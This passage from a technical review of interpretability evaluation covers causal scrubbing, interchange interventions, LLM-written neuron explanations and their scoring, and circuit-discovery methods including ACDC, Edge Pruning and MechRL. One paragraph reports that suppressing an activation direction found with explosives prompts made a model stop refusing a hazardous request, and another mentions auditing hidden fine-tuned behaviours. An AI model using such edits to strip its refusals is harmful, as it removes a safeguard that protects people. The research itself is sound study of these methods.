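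In **causal scrubbing**, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in 2022, the researcher replaces activations in ways that should not change the answer if the hypothesis is right. For the input "square square, circle circle", the researcher takes g's activation from a random input whose first pair also matches, such as "star star, circle moon", and takes everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant from arbitrary inputs. The answer should still be "yes". If later layers also use g to tell squares from stars, accuracy falls.

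If the network is normally right 98% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time, and the scrubbed network is right 74% of the time, the hypothesis accounts for half of the network's advantage over guessing. The test does little to rule out vague hypotheses. For example, under the hypothesis that g carries every detail of the input, its activation can be replaced only with the value from an identical input, so the output doesn't change and the hypothesis passes automatically.

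**Interchange interventions** make replacements that should change the output in a specific way. For example, we can copy g's activation from "star moon, circle moon" into the run on the same input, "square square, circle circle". The network normally answers "yes" to both inputs, because both pairs match in one and neither matches in the other. After the swap, the first pair's result should be "different" and the second pair's should still be "same", so the hypothesis predicts "no". If g carried the final answer instead, the output would still be "yes". The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which the network's output matches the prediction.

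Geiger (2025) treats both methods as tests of causal abstraction, the claim that an algorithm is a simplified description of a network that also predicts the effects of interventions. Earlier work on a network trained on the shapes task found no group of neurons that fitted the algorithm, but it did find a fit after rotating the activation space, which is what distributed alignment search (DAS) does.

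A middling IIA can mean that the hypothesis is wrong for every input or right for only some. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are simple comparisons that are each true half the time. Using DAS, they found a place in the seventh layer that seemed to carry the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78.

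Li and colleagues then looked for a large group of inputs in which nearly every pair could be swapped successfully in both directions. In that group, "A and B" was almost always false, so the answer depended only on C. This suggests that the feature tracked C rather than the answer. The observed number is consistent with this, because a feature that carried only C would agree with the prediction whenever C was true in the source input and 62.5% of the time otherwise, which gives 0.81 overall. When they added "A and B" to the hypothesis as a separate variable, DAS found a nearly perfect match for it elsewhere in the model.

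### When the mapping is too flexible

An interchange intervention needs a mapping that specifies where in the activations each variable sits. DAS allows only rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the mapping can be any reversible function, and proved that almost any algorithm then fits almost any network perfectly. The theorem has five assumptions:

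- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer's activation identifies the input uniquely.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If an activation identifies the input, a complicated enough mapping can recover the input and calculate any variable from it. And if each output has an activation that produces it, the mapping can be set up so that every swap produces an activation that gives the output the algorithm predicts. The mapping then contains the algorithm's steps, whether or not the network does.

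In experiments, mappings of this kind even worked on networks that could not do the task, a case the theorem does not cover. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for IOI with one intermediate variable, the order of the names. With an eight-layer neural network as the mapping, IIA was nearly perfect on Pythia-410M at every stage of training, including before training began. With a rotation instead, IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. But on the shapes task, no mapping they tried fit an algorithm that first copies one of the shapes, and IIA stayed near 50%.

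Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it to an old philosophical argument that, on a loose enough definition, any physical object implements any computation. They think a perfect alignment of this kind still counts as implementation, because the swaps give real control over the network, but that it may lack explanatory value. People want explanations that predict what a system will do on untested inputs, and a contrived mapping is unlikely to help. They cite work in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict a model's behaviour on new versions of a task, such as the same question about prices in another currency.

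The evidence from Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. Their flexible IOI mapping failed when the test prompts used different names from the training prompts. Testing on new names and testing on a model with random weights are therefore both useful checks, since either would have shown that the perfect score was misleading. The reply leaves open how complex a mapping should be allowed to be. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable in a pretrained language model that requires a nonlinear mapping, but they expect that some will. Restricting the search to linear mappings is not a complete safeguard, because in Sutter and colleagues' experiments a rotation sometimes reached a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the rotation had learned part of the task.

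### Whether the intervention changed the right thing

All of these interventions rest on the assumption that they change only the intended property. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well this holds for methods that use a probe to edit a property in a model's activations. They gave BERT sentences with a missing verb, such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The verb should agree with "boy", so an edit that makes the subject plural should change the grammatical number of "boy" in the activation without changing that of "keys".

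They checked the edits with separate validation probes, trained on different data in which the two nouns' numbers were unrelated. Two measures follow:

- **Completeness** is how close the probe's reading of the edited property comes to the target. If the probe gives an 80% probability of plural after the edit, completeness is 0.8. For an edit that is meant to erase the property, the target is 50–50. A reading of 70% singular is 0.2 away, out of a possible 0.5, so completeness is 0.6.
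- **Selectivity** is how little the reading of the *other* property changes. (This is a different measure from the selectivity of a probe on control tasks.)

Canby and colleagues combine completeness and selectivity into a reliability score, their harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. An edit that does nothing has a selectivity of 1 and a completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0. An edit with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.64.

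All six methods tested showed a tradeoff between the two, and none was reliable at every layer. Nonlinear edits did better in early and middle layers, and linear edits did better in later layers. Methods that erase a property, including the repeated removal of probe directions used in amnesic probing, were far less reliable than methods that replace it with the opposite value. More reliable edits also changed BERT's choice of verb more.

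The experiments covered one older model and two properties with two values each. RAVEL, another benchmark from 2024, evaluates interchange interventions in a broadly similar way. Li and colleagues have since used RAVEL's factual-recall data to look for groups of inputs on which an imperfect intervention works.

The measures also depend on the validation probes, which can detect information that BERT does not use. An edit could therefore get a high completeness score by changing a copy of the property that has no effect on the verb, while leaving the copy that matters unchanged.

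## Language models that write explanations of neurons and features

All of these tests start from a hypothesis. A large language model has far more neurons and features than people could describe by hand, so since 2023 researchers have had other language models write the descriptions, and usually score them too.

### The basic procedure

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the steps:

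1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 excerpts of text and record how strongly the neuron fires at each token.
2. Show GPT-4 the 20 excerpts with the strongest activations and ask for a short explanation, such as "days of the week".
3. Give the explanation, without the activations, to another copy of GPT-4 (the simulator), which predicts the neuron's activation at every token of some test excerpts.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly.

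OpenAI's announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but that the "vast majority" of explanations scored poorly. Bills and colleagues' paper of the same title studied one layer closely, where the average score was 0.147. They raised the average to 0.718 by replacing single neurons with directions in activation space, which they adjusted by gradient descent to match the explanations. This shows that explainable directions exist, but not that the model uses them.

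### How a wrong explanation can score perfectly

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" and an explanation that reads "the years 2000 and 2001". The test uses ten excerpts, half of them chosen for their strong activations and half at random. With one number per excerpt to keep the arithmetic simple, a typical test looks like this:

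| Excerpts | Real activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| Five strongest, all containing "2000" | 10 | 10 |
| Five random, containing neither year | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 1, although half of the explanation is false. A random excerpt containing "2001" would reveal the mistake, but if 1% of excerpts contain it, there is a 95% chance (0.99⁵) that none of the five does. Even if one does, and the simulator wrongly predicts 10 for it, the correlation only falls to 0.82. An explanation like "numbers" would be more likely to get a low score, because many random excerpts contain a number. The score mainly fails to detect errors in explanations that are slightly too broad.

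To test an explanation of a neuron, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the explanation covers and put each one in a sentence, to see whether the neuron fired on them. They also collected text on which the neuron fired and checked whether the explanation covered it. They tested 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of what their explanations covered, and the explanations covered 50% of what the neurons fired on. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

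The 50% slightly understates how good the explanations are, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, while Bills and colleagues had only tried to explain the strongest activations. But the same low threshold makes the 64% overstate how good they are.

### Which errors each scorer catches

In detection, a language model uses the explanation to predict whether each held-out text activates the component, instead of predicting numerical activations as the simulator does. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested 100 neurons this way, each with ten texts that activated it and ten that didn't. The average accuracy was 87%, compared with 50% for guessing.

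Detection accuracy can be misleading because half of the test texts activate the neuron or feature, a far larger share than in ordinary text. Suppose predictions based on an explanation are correct for 95% of active texts and 95% of inactive ones, and the neuron fires on one passage in 1,000. In 100,000 passages, the predictions would correctly flag 95 as active and wrongly flag about 5,000.

Fuzzing, the test Heap and colleagues ran on random networks, checks whether the marked tokens in a text are the ones that activate the component. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) recommends using fuzzing and detection together because they catch different errors. For example, if a feature fires on "the" in legal contracts, the explanation "the word 'the'" would do well on fuzzing because it identifies the right token. It would do badly on detection because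 nearly every text that doesn't activate the feature also contains "the". The explanation "legal contracts" would do well on detection but badly on fuzzing.

Neither would catch the mistake about "2001" if the texts that don't activate the component are chosen at random. Catching it requires near-miss examples, which either resemble the activating texts but lack the supposed trigger, or fit the explanation in a way that the activating texts did not. To find explanations that are too narrow, researchers need texts that activate the component less strongly. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) tests descriptions on the 100 texts with the strongest activations, on the next 400, and on a second corpus.

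All of these scorers measure how well an explanation predicts activations. Bills and colleagues also tried a score based on the model's output, in which they replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions:

ablation score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations) / (change in output with the neuron's average activation).

If using the average changes the model's next-token probabilities by 0.010 and using the predictions changes them by 0.004, the score is 0.6. This score penalises errors in proportion to their effect on the output. It takes much more compute than correlation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation.

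Even a perfect ablation score does not show what the neuron contributes. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which could be counting sentences or signalling that the next word needs a capital letter. The explanation "full stops" predicts its activations equally well in both cases. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a real neuron with this problem in Llama-3.1-8B. The neuron adds "John" to the output for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automated description of when it activates does not mention "John". *Circuit Insights* (2025) cites evidence that descriptions improve when the explainer sees both what activates a feature and which outputs it promotes.

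Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions to test whether the model uses the information named in an explanation. For neurons supposedly about years, they would copy the neurons' activations from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" and check whether the answer changed to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the model's answers did depend on some neurons that GPT-4's explanations mostly failed to identify.

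| Test | Catches | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Wrong tokens and wrong relative strengths | Explanations that are slightly too broad |
| Detection with random silent texts | Explanations that ignore context | Slightly too broad explanations; the wrong token in the right text |
| Fuzzing | The wrong token in the right text | Explanations that ignore context |
| Near-miss examples | Explanations that are too broad | Other, unrelated triggers |
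| Replacement with predicted activations | Prediction errors that affect the output | What the component contributes to the output |
| Interchange intervention | Information that the model encodes but does not use | Components whose effect others can replace |

A good simulation or detection score therefore shows that an explanation predicts when a component is active on text similar to the test text. It doesn't show whether the model uses the component, or for what. It also doesn't show that training produced the pattern, because, as Méloux and colleagues note, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can yield plausible explanations of random networks.

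The scores are also noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 SAE features in each of two models, then repeated the scoring with different samples of activating text. Differences between features that persisted across samples accounted for at most 18% of the variation in detection scores and none of the variation in simulation scores. A feature that scored in the top ten on one sample was about as likely as any other to do so on the next. Paraphrasing the explanations also changed fuzzing scores substantially.

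This could be partly because the features were about equally easy to explain, which would leave few lasting differences between them. But it is a serious problem for a search that keeps the highest-scoring features. Averages were steadier, with mean detection scores in the smaller model ranging from 0.655 to 0.688 across four very different collections of text.

### From one label to repeated tests

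Bills and colleagues had already found that scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on the neuron's responses to them. Researchers at MIT extended this into an "automated interpretability agent", a language model that chooses its own inputs and uses the responses to decide what to test next. *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024) describes how the agent might study an artificial neuron that responds to ground transport. After seeing a high value for "car", it could try planes and boats, and conclude that the neuron responds to "road transportation, and not air or sea travel". This is nearly right, but testing trains would show that the neuron also responds to rail transport.

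The neuron in that example comes from FIND, a benchmark of functions whose correct descriptions are known because researchers built the functions themselves. The agent did better than existing methods but still failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately. It tended to miss details where a function was noisy or irregular, probably because it tried too few inputs there. Giving it relevant examples at the start helped considerably.

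In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built a system with two loops and tested it mainly on SAE features in Google's Gemma-2 models.

The **discovery loop** looks for features related to a given topic, such as Spanish. It runs the model on labelled groups of prompts, clusters prompts with similar activations, and tests which features are more active in one group than in the others, correcting for the number of features tested. A language model then screens the candidates. In a test on five language families, it kept between 0.2% and 4% of them.

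The **explanation loop** starts from one feature and a label based on its strongest activations. The agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them, and revises the label in light of the failures. After up to four revisions, the system ranks all the labels on seven measures and picks the one with the best average rank:

- detection and fuzzing scores
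- a language model's ratings of how well active and silent texts fit the label
- the similarity between the label and the active texts, according to a text-embedding model
- a language model's overall rating of the label
- the size and the statistical significance of the difference in activation between the two sets of prompts

Some of these measures are weak. The fuzzing test marks random tokens in active texts and counts every "yes" as a success, so a vague label that could apply to any token would score well.

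Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that revision consistently improves on one-shot labels, but their rankings are not good evidence of this. A revised label ranked first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini wrote the labels, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet (on only 60 features). Each feature had one original label and up to four revised ones. With five equally good labels, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time. The Gemini and Claude results are about that, and GPT-4o mini's original labels ranked first almost twice as often as the 20% expected by chance. This comparison is rough because the revision loop can stop early and leave fewer labels to rank.

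Individual cases are more persuasive. One feature's original label described knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, and missed the informal French that the revised labels identified. Even here, the measurements varied a lot between two revised labels that described informal French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting in nearly the same words. The difference in activation was large and in the right direction for one label (*d* = 2.24), but in the wrong direction for the other (*d* = −0.72).

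The best evidence for the discovery loop comes from a small transformer trained to have mostly zero weights. Other researchers had already identified four neurons in it that help close quotation marks in Python code, and the loop found two of them. It had little chance of finding a third, which fires on both single and double quotes, because it was searching for neurons that distinguish the two. The explanation loop labelled the top neurons for 14 kinds of Python code, and its labels predicted responses to new prompts with 75% accuracy.

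The system can also test a feature's effect on output, but the ranking does not use this test by default. In one demonstration, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando suppressed a direction that the discovery loop had found using prompts about explosives. The model then stopped refusing a hazardous request but still refused an unrelated one. With GPT-4o mini, explaining a feature this way costs about 0.6 cents, roughly 30 times as much as a one-shot label.

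### The argument that most neurons are understandable

The poor result from Bills and colleagues was one reason researchers studied SAE features instead of neurons. Nick Cammarata, who started that project at OpenAI, now thinks the field drew the wrong conclusion. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, his October 2026 essay for the AI start-up Goodfire, argues that most neurons can be understood directly and that agents can test explanations of them at scale.

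Some of Cammarata's evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image model that helped persuade researchers that neurons mix unrelated concepts arbitrarily. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the model with newer architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, and judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He attributes much of the remaining mixing to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one role and gradually extends it to related ones. For example, one language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

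For language models, Cammarata cites a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which counted a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations separately. About 90% of these had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. By the loosest measure in the 2023 project, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable. He warns that the new percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

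The essay drew both enthusiasm and criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three objections:

- Chris Potts of Stanford, one of Huang's co-authors, regards the essay as not much more than a hunch, and thinks that it leaves the underlying problems as hard as before.
- Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the share of a leading model's workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%. He thinks that the essay gives people outside the field an unrealistic impression of it.
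- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture.

Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. This partly reconciles his 90% with Hilton's 0.01%, because a researcher could label every neuron correctly and still not know how thousands of them together produce an answer.

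Potts's objection had more force in October than it does now. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published technical results from Goodfire on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which another model then used in several tests:

- It predicted whether a neuron would fire on a passage with 95% accuracy, when the other passages were random text.
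- It simulated the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the damage from ablating it, as a share of the most that could be undone.
- It wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 73% result is the most informative because it measures an effect on the model's output. The detection result has the weakness described above, since random text rarely includes near misses. Writing text that strongly activates a neuron does not test the breadth of an explanation either. Someone who believed that a neuron responds to "2000 and 2001" could activate it by writing only "2000".

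Tigges and colleagues also found that ablating the weakest 92% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers, of which only a few run on each token, raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had similarly reported, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the ablation on 23 open models and found a less encouraging trend. With the rise in error again limited to 2.9%, the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 38% of its neurons on each token and the largest only 22%, but the largest has so many more neurons that this left about twenty times as many to explain.

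testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that such results depend on which prompts researchers test. A central purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and an explanation that works on ordinary text may not work there.

A more practical test is whether described neurons are useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had added to a model.

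## Reinforcement learning that searches over components and probes

A researcher who has a description of every neuron still has to find which components carry out a particular behaviour. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so testing each one alone takes 144 ablations, but there are 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets of heads. The model also has about 32,000 edges between components. Researchers have searched such spaces by testing every component, by removing edges greedily, by training a mask with gradient descent and, most recently, with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a function that picks the next action based on the observations so far. Training makes the choices that led to reward more likely.

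### Exhaustive and greedy search

Testing each component alone is exact and needs no training, but it discards redundant components, such as both inputs of max(a, b) when a = b = 1.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, which removes edges one after another:

1. Start with the whole model and work back from the output towards the input.
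2. At each component, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with the value from a corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much this increases the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's. If the increase is below a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, restore it.

On max(a, b), ACDC removes whichever input it tries first and keeps the other, because removing both would change the output. The input it keeps is a real cause, but which one it keeps depends on the order of the tests. Conmy and colleagues found that the order changed their results on one task. Small increases in divergence can also add up, because ACDC applies its threshold to each removal separately. With a threshold of 0.001, it would allow a thousand removals that each raise the divergence by 0.0009, for a total increase of 0.9.

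On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It was worse at finding heads that make the right answer less likely. In indirect object identification (IOI), it missed these heads when scoring circuits on logit difference, and with KL divergence it found them only at very small thresholds.

### Masks trained by gradient descent

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, gave every edge an adjustable weight z between 0 and 1. The input to component i is then

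Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ],

where yⱼ is component j's output on the original prompt and ỹⱼ is its output on the corrupted one. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, with a penalty for keeping too many edges, and the program finally rounds each weight to 0 or 1. The model's own parameters stay fixed.

On 200 IOI prompts, with each method removing 96.6% of the edges, Edge Pruning reached a KL divergence of 0.25 in 46 minutes. ACDC reached 0.92 in over five hours, and edge attribution patching (EAP) reached 3.47 in 21 seconds. Edge Pruning also recovered the circuits of two compiled Tracr models exactly. In a search that needed 32 GPUs, it found a circuit of 1,464 edges among the 3.9 million in CodeLlama-13B. This circuit evaluated logical expressions with 87% accuracy, compared with 89% for the whole model.

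A mask with this much freedom can also fit a network with no mechanism to find. Conmy and colleagues tested an earlier mask method, subnetwork probing, on trained networks and on networks whose weights they had reset. The method matched the trained networks much better, but it could partly match the reset ones too, especially with zero ablation. Conmy and colleagues did not test Edge Pruning, which came later.

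Masks can also select whole heads. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) used them to find heads that control whether a model reports the position of an injected signal. The masks selected 2.8 to 4.2% of the heads in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. On validation data, these heads had more effect than random sets of the same size from the same layers. Random sets are an easy baseline to beat, since training selected the heads for their effect.

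Distributed alignment search (DAS) made a similar change to the search for variables. Researchers previously tried hand-picked locations one by one, as *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes. DAS uses gradient descent instead, although the researcher still has to choose the layer and token.

### The first version of MechRL

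Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a policy to search GPT-2 small. In the first version, from May 2026, each action picked one of the 144 attention heads. The program then set that head's output to zero and calculated

reward = damage to the task − damage to the model's general performance.

The second term discourages the policy from picking heads that the model needs for any kind of text.

On IOI, the policy found S-Inhibition heads but no Name Movers, although the Name Movers supply the answer. The reward explains this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose removing one Name Mover lowers the logit difference by 1.0 but the backups restore 0.9, so the damage to the task is 0.1. Suppose also that removing an S-Inhibition head lowers it by 0.8 and nothing compensates, so the damage is 0.8. Subtracting general damage of 0.05 in both cases gives rewards of 0.05 and 0.75. Any search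 that maximises this reward will favour the S-Inhibition head, however it chooses what to test.

Rewarding the removal of several heads at once would not be enough to fix this, because the backups take over even when every Name Mover is removed. The search would have to remove the backups in the same test. The second term can also hide important heads. A head that copies names in all kinds of text might be essential for IOI and still get a low reward, because removing it makes the model worse on other text too.

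EAP can give low scores to S-Inhibition heads, which MechRL's reward favours, so an attribution search might discard them. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) therefore sets a lenient cutoff when it uses EAP to shortlist edges, and then trains a mask on the shortlist.

Khadka also ran the policy on docstring completion, in which the model has to name the next argument in a Python function's docstring. Random picks scored 1.395 and the ceiling was 2.175. The policy scored 2.103, closing 91% of the gap. But most of this gain came from a planner that tested five candidates before each pick and kept the best. Without the planner, the policy scored 1.467, closing only 9% of the gap. Random picks with the same planner would be a fairer baseline than random picks alone.

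With 50 picks and five candidates for each, the planner can run up to 250 tests, whereas testing every head once takes 144. The search space is small enough that researchers can check the policy's answer against the complete ranking, but they could also get the answer from that ranking without the policy.

### The revised version

In the revised paper, the policy removes edges instead of picking heads, and the search space is too large to search exhaustively. A preliminary step scores the roughly 32,000 edges with edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and keeps the top 3,000. At each step the policy can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut every remaining outgoing edge from one component, or stop. The program replaces each cut edge's value with its value from a corrupted prompt.

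Let k be the number of edges left and f the faithfulness, which is 1 when the circuit's output matches the model's exactly and 0 when every edge is cut. The value of a circuit is

Φ = (1 − k/3000) − 5 · max(0, τ − f),

where τ is the faithfulness of all 3,000 edges together. The reward for each step is the change in Φ. Cutting 30 edges earns 0.01, so once f is below τ, the cut is worth making only if it lowers f by less than 0.002.

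Khadka trained one policy on twelve behaviours, four variants each of IOI, greater-than and docstring completion. Khadka then applied it to seven unseen behaviours, including subject–verb agreement, acronyms and simple syllogisms. Without further training, its circuits had a faithfulness of 0.997 for gendered pronouns but only 0.83 to 0.87 for four of the others. Brief extra training on each behaviour raised all four to between 0.89 and 0.94.

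The best evidence of transfer is a comparison with policies trained from scratch on the same seven behaviours. Those policies had 200 rounds of training, compared with 80 for the policy that had already learned from the other twelve behaviours, but their circuits were still 1.3 to 3.3 times as large as that policy's. The transfer may partly consist of simply learning to cut many edges early, since the policies trained from scratch soon reached the faithfulness target but were slow to prune.

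The policy also did more than copy the EAP-IG ranking. Between 30 and 50% of the edges it kept would not be in a circuit of the same size made from the top-ranked edges. Deleting these lower-ranked edges reduced faithfulness on nine of ten behaviours.

Khadka found that the circuits contained most or all of the heads and MLP layers that other researchers had identified, such as 11 of 12 for subject–verb agreement. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-2 small has only 156 heads and MLP layers. Before the extra training, the circuits for the unseen behaviours had 480 to 1,175 edges, so a circuit could contain most of the known components just because it included most of the model's heads and layers. A better test would compare the circuits with random ones of the same size.

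The paper acknowledges that searching separately for each behaviour gives circuits that are smaller or need less compute. The table shows the number of edges, with faithfulness in brackets, for six of the ten behaviours compared. The policy had not seen the last three in its main training, and its results for them were measured after the extra training.

| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG, greedy selection | MechRL policy |
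|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 (0.90) | 1,000 (0.91) | 1,123 (0.96) |
| Greater-than | 84 (0.94) | 100 (0.93) | 464 (0.98) |
| Docstring | 502 (0.94) | 2,000 (0.90) | 725 (0.89) |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 (0.94) | 100 (0.98) | 390 (0.99) |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 (0.92) | 2,000 (0.90) | 700 (0.94) |
| Country–capital | 113 (0.72) | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) |

ACDC found the smallest circuits on nine of the ten behaviours, but on country–capital it never reached a faithfulness of 0.9. EAP-IG selection needs no forward passes once the scores are available, and its circuits were smaller than the policy's on four behaviours. Khadka did not include Edge Pruning in the comparison.

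### When a policy could pay for itself

Training a policy is a fixed cost, so it has to save compute on later searches. If training takes T forward passes, an ordinary search takes s and the trained policy takes p, the policy breaks even after

N = T / (s − p)

searches. MechRL's training took about 614,000 passes. On the ten behaviours, ACDC needed 8,300 passes on average and the policy about 2,500, so the policy would break even after roughly 106 behaviours, if its larger circuits were acceptable. The extra training takes another 41,000 passes per behaviour, which is more than ACDC used on any of them. A policy that needs this step never catches up.

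Reinforcement learning is more promising when each test takes a lot of compute, when many searches share a structure, and when the result of one test changes which test is worth running next. It is a poor fit for single-head ablation, because a head's score doesn't depend on what the search has already tried. Gradients are also a strong alternative wherever the search can use them.

*Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, a Stanford student project, does not examine components, but its setting suits reinforcement learning better. Tey and Jiang trained a language model to work out a hidden program by choosing inputs, seeing the outputs and writing code to reproduce them. The hidden program supplies no gradient, and each output helps determine which input to try next. After training on 96 programs, the model's code reproduced an average of 61% of test cases on 11 new programs,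 up from 28% before training. The trained model also made better use of its five turns, often reaching its best answer on the fourth or fifth.

### How researchers choose probes now

Researchers also search over probes, usually by sweeping a fixed set of options. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) varied the layer, the way of combining tokens and the strength of regularisation, and kept the combination with the highest AUC, which is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The chosen probes were 72 to 77% accurate on held-out code, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right about half the time.

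*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) used one kind of probe to pick the five best layers, then compared other kinds at those layers only. This staged search saves compute but can miss a probe that works best at a layer already ruled out. The paper scored probes by how well they carried over between domains, which is a stricter test than ordinary accuracy.

Accuracy can also fail to rank the candidates because too many of them score perfectly. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of steering a model by editing its activations, including one that picks attention heads by probe accuracy. Depending on the task, 643 to 745 of the 1,152 heads had perfect probes. On one task with 650 such heads, steering never produced the intended behaviour. The probes had learned to distinguish prompts with an instruction, such as "Answer in lowercase", from the same prompts without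 it. A head could therefore score perfectly because its activations reflected the extra words, even if it played no part in following the instruction.

With this method, Qwen3-8B complied 3.2% of the time on average across five such instructions, the same as with no steering. Four other steering methods reached 38 to 39%. The methods differ in more than how they choose heads, so the gap can't all be due to accuracy.

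### A probe search as a decision problem

In this illustrative design, whose numbers are invented, a policy searches GPT-2 small for information that the model uses in indirect object identification (IOI). Each action specifies a property to predict, a set of prompts, a layer and a token position. A program then trains a probe on that choice, tests it on held-out prompts and returns a reward. The policy receives all its earlier results and can train 20 probes.

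Suppose it has tried these three:

| Property, layer and position | Accuracy | Accuracy on arbitrary labels | Selectivity | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object changes hands; layer 1, at the object | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Whether the prompt opens with "When" or "After"; layer 6, last token | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Whether the repeated name came first or second; layer 8, last token | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

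Selectivity is the first column of numbers minus the second. To measure the causal effect, the program patches the probe's direction from a prompt where the property differs. It records how far the logit difference moves in the predicted direction, as a share of the full change between the two prompts, then subtracts the result of patching a random direction.

A reward for accuracy favours the first probe, which only recognises the input word. Because the policy also chooses the property, it can raise this reward by choosing properties that are easier to predict. A reward for selectivity alone favours the second probe, which reads information that barely affects the choice of name. Adding selectivity and causal effect gives the three probes scores of 0.05, 0.44 and 0.85, so the third ranks highest.

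Adding the two terms can still rank a probe that doesn't affect the answer above one that does. The second probe's score of 0.44 would beat the 0.40 of a probe with a selectivity of 0.10 and an effect of 0.30. Multiplying the terms would reverse that order.

The combined reward would miss information that the model stores in two redundant places, and it could favour a direction that works through a normally dormant pathway. The policy could also choose prompts on which the probe does well, so the researcher should fix the test prompts in advance. Once the causal effect is part of the reward, it no longer counts as validation, but the researcher could still validate the results with new names, new sentence patterns and a copy of the model with random weights.

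This example has only 720 combinations if there are four properties, three sets of prompts, twelve layers and five positions. A program could try them all. A policy would make sense only in a much larger space, for instance if a language model wrote the properties and prompts.

### The closest published systems

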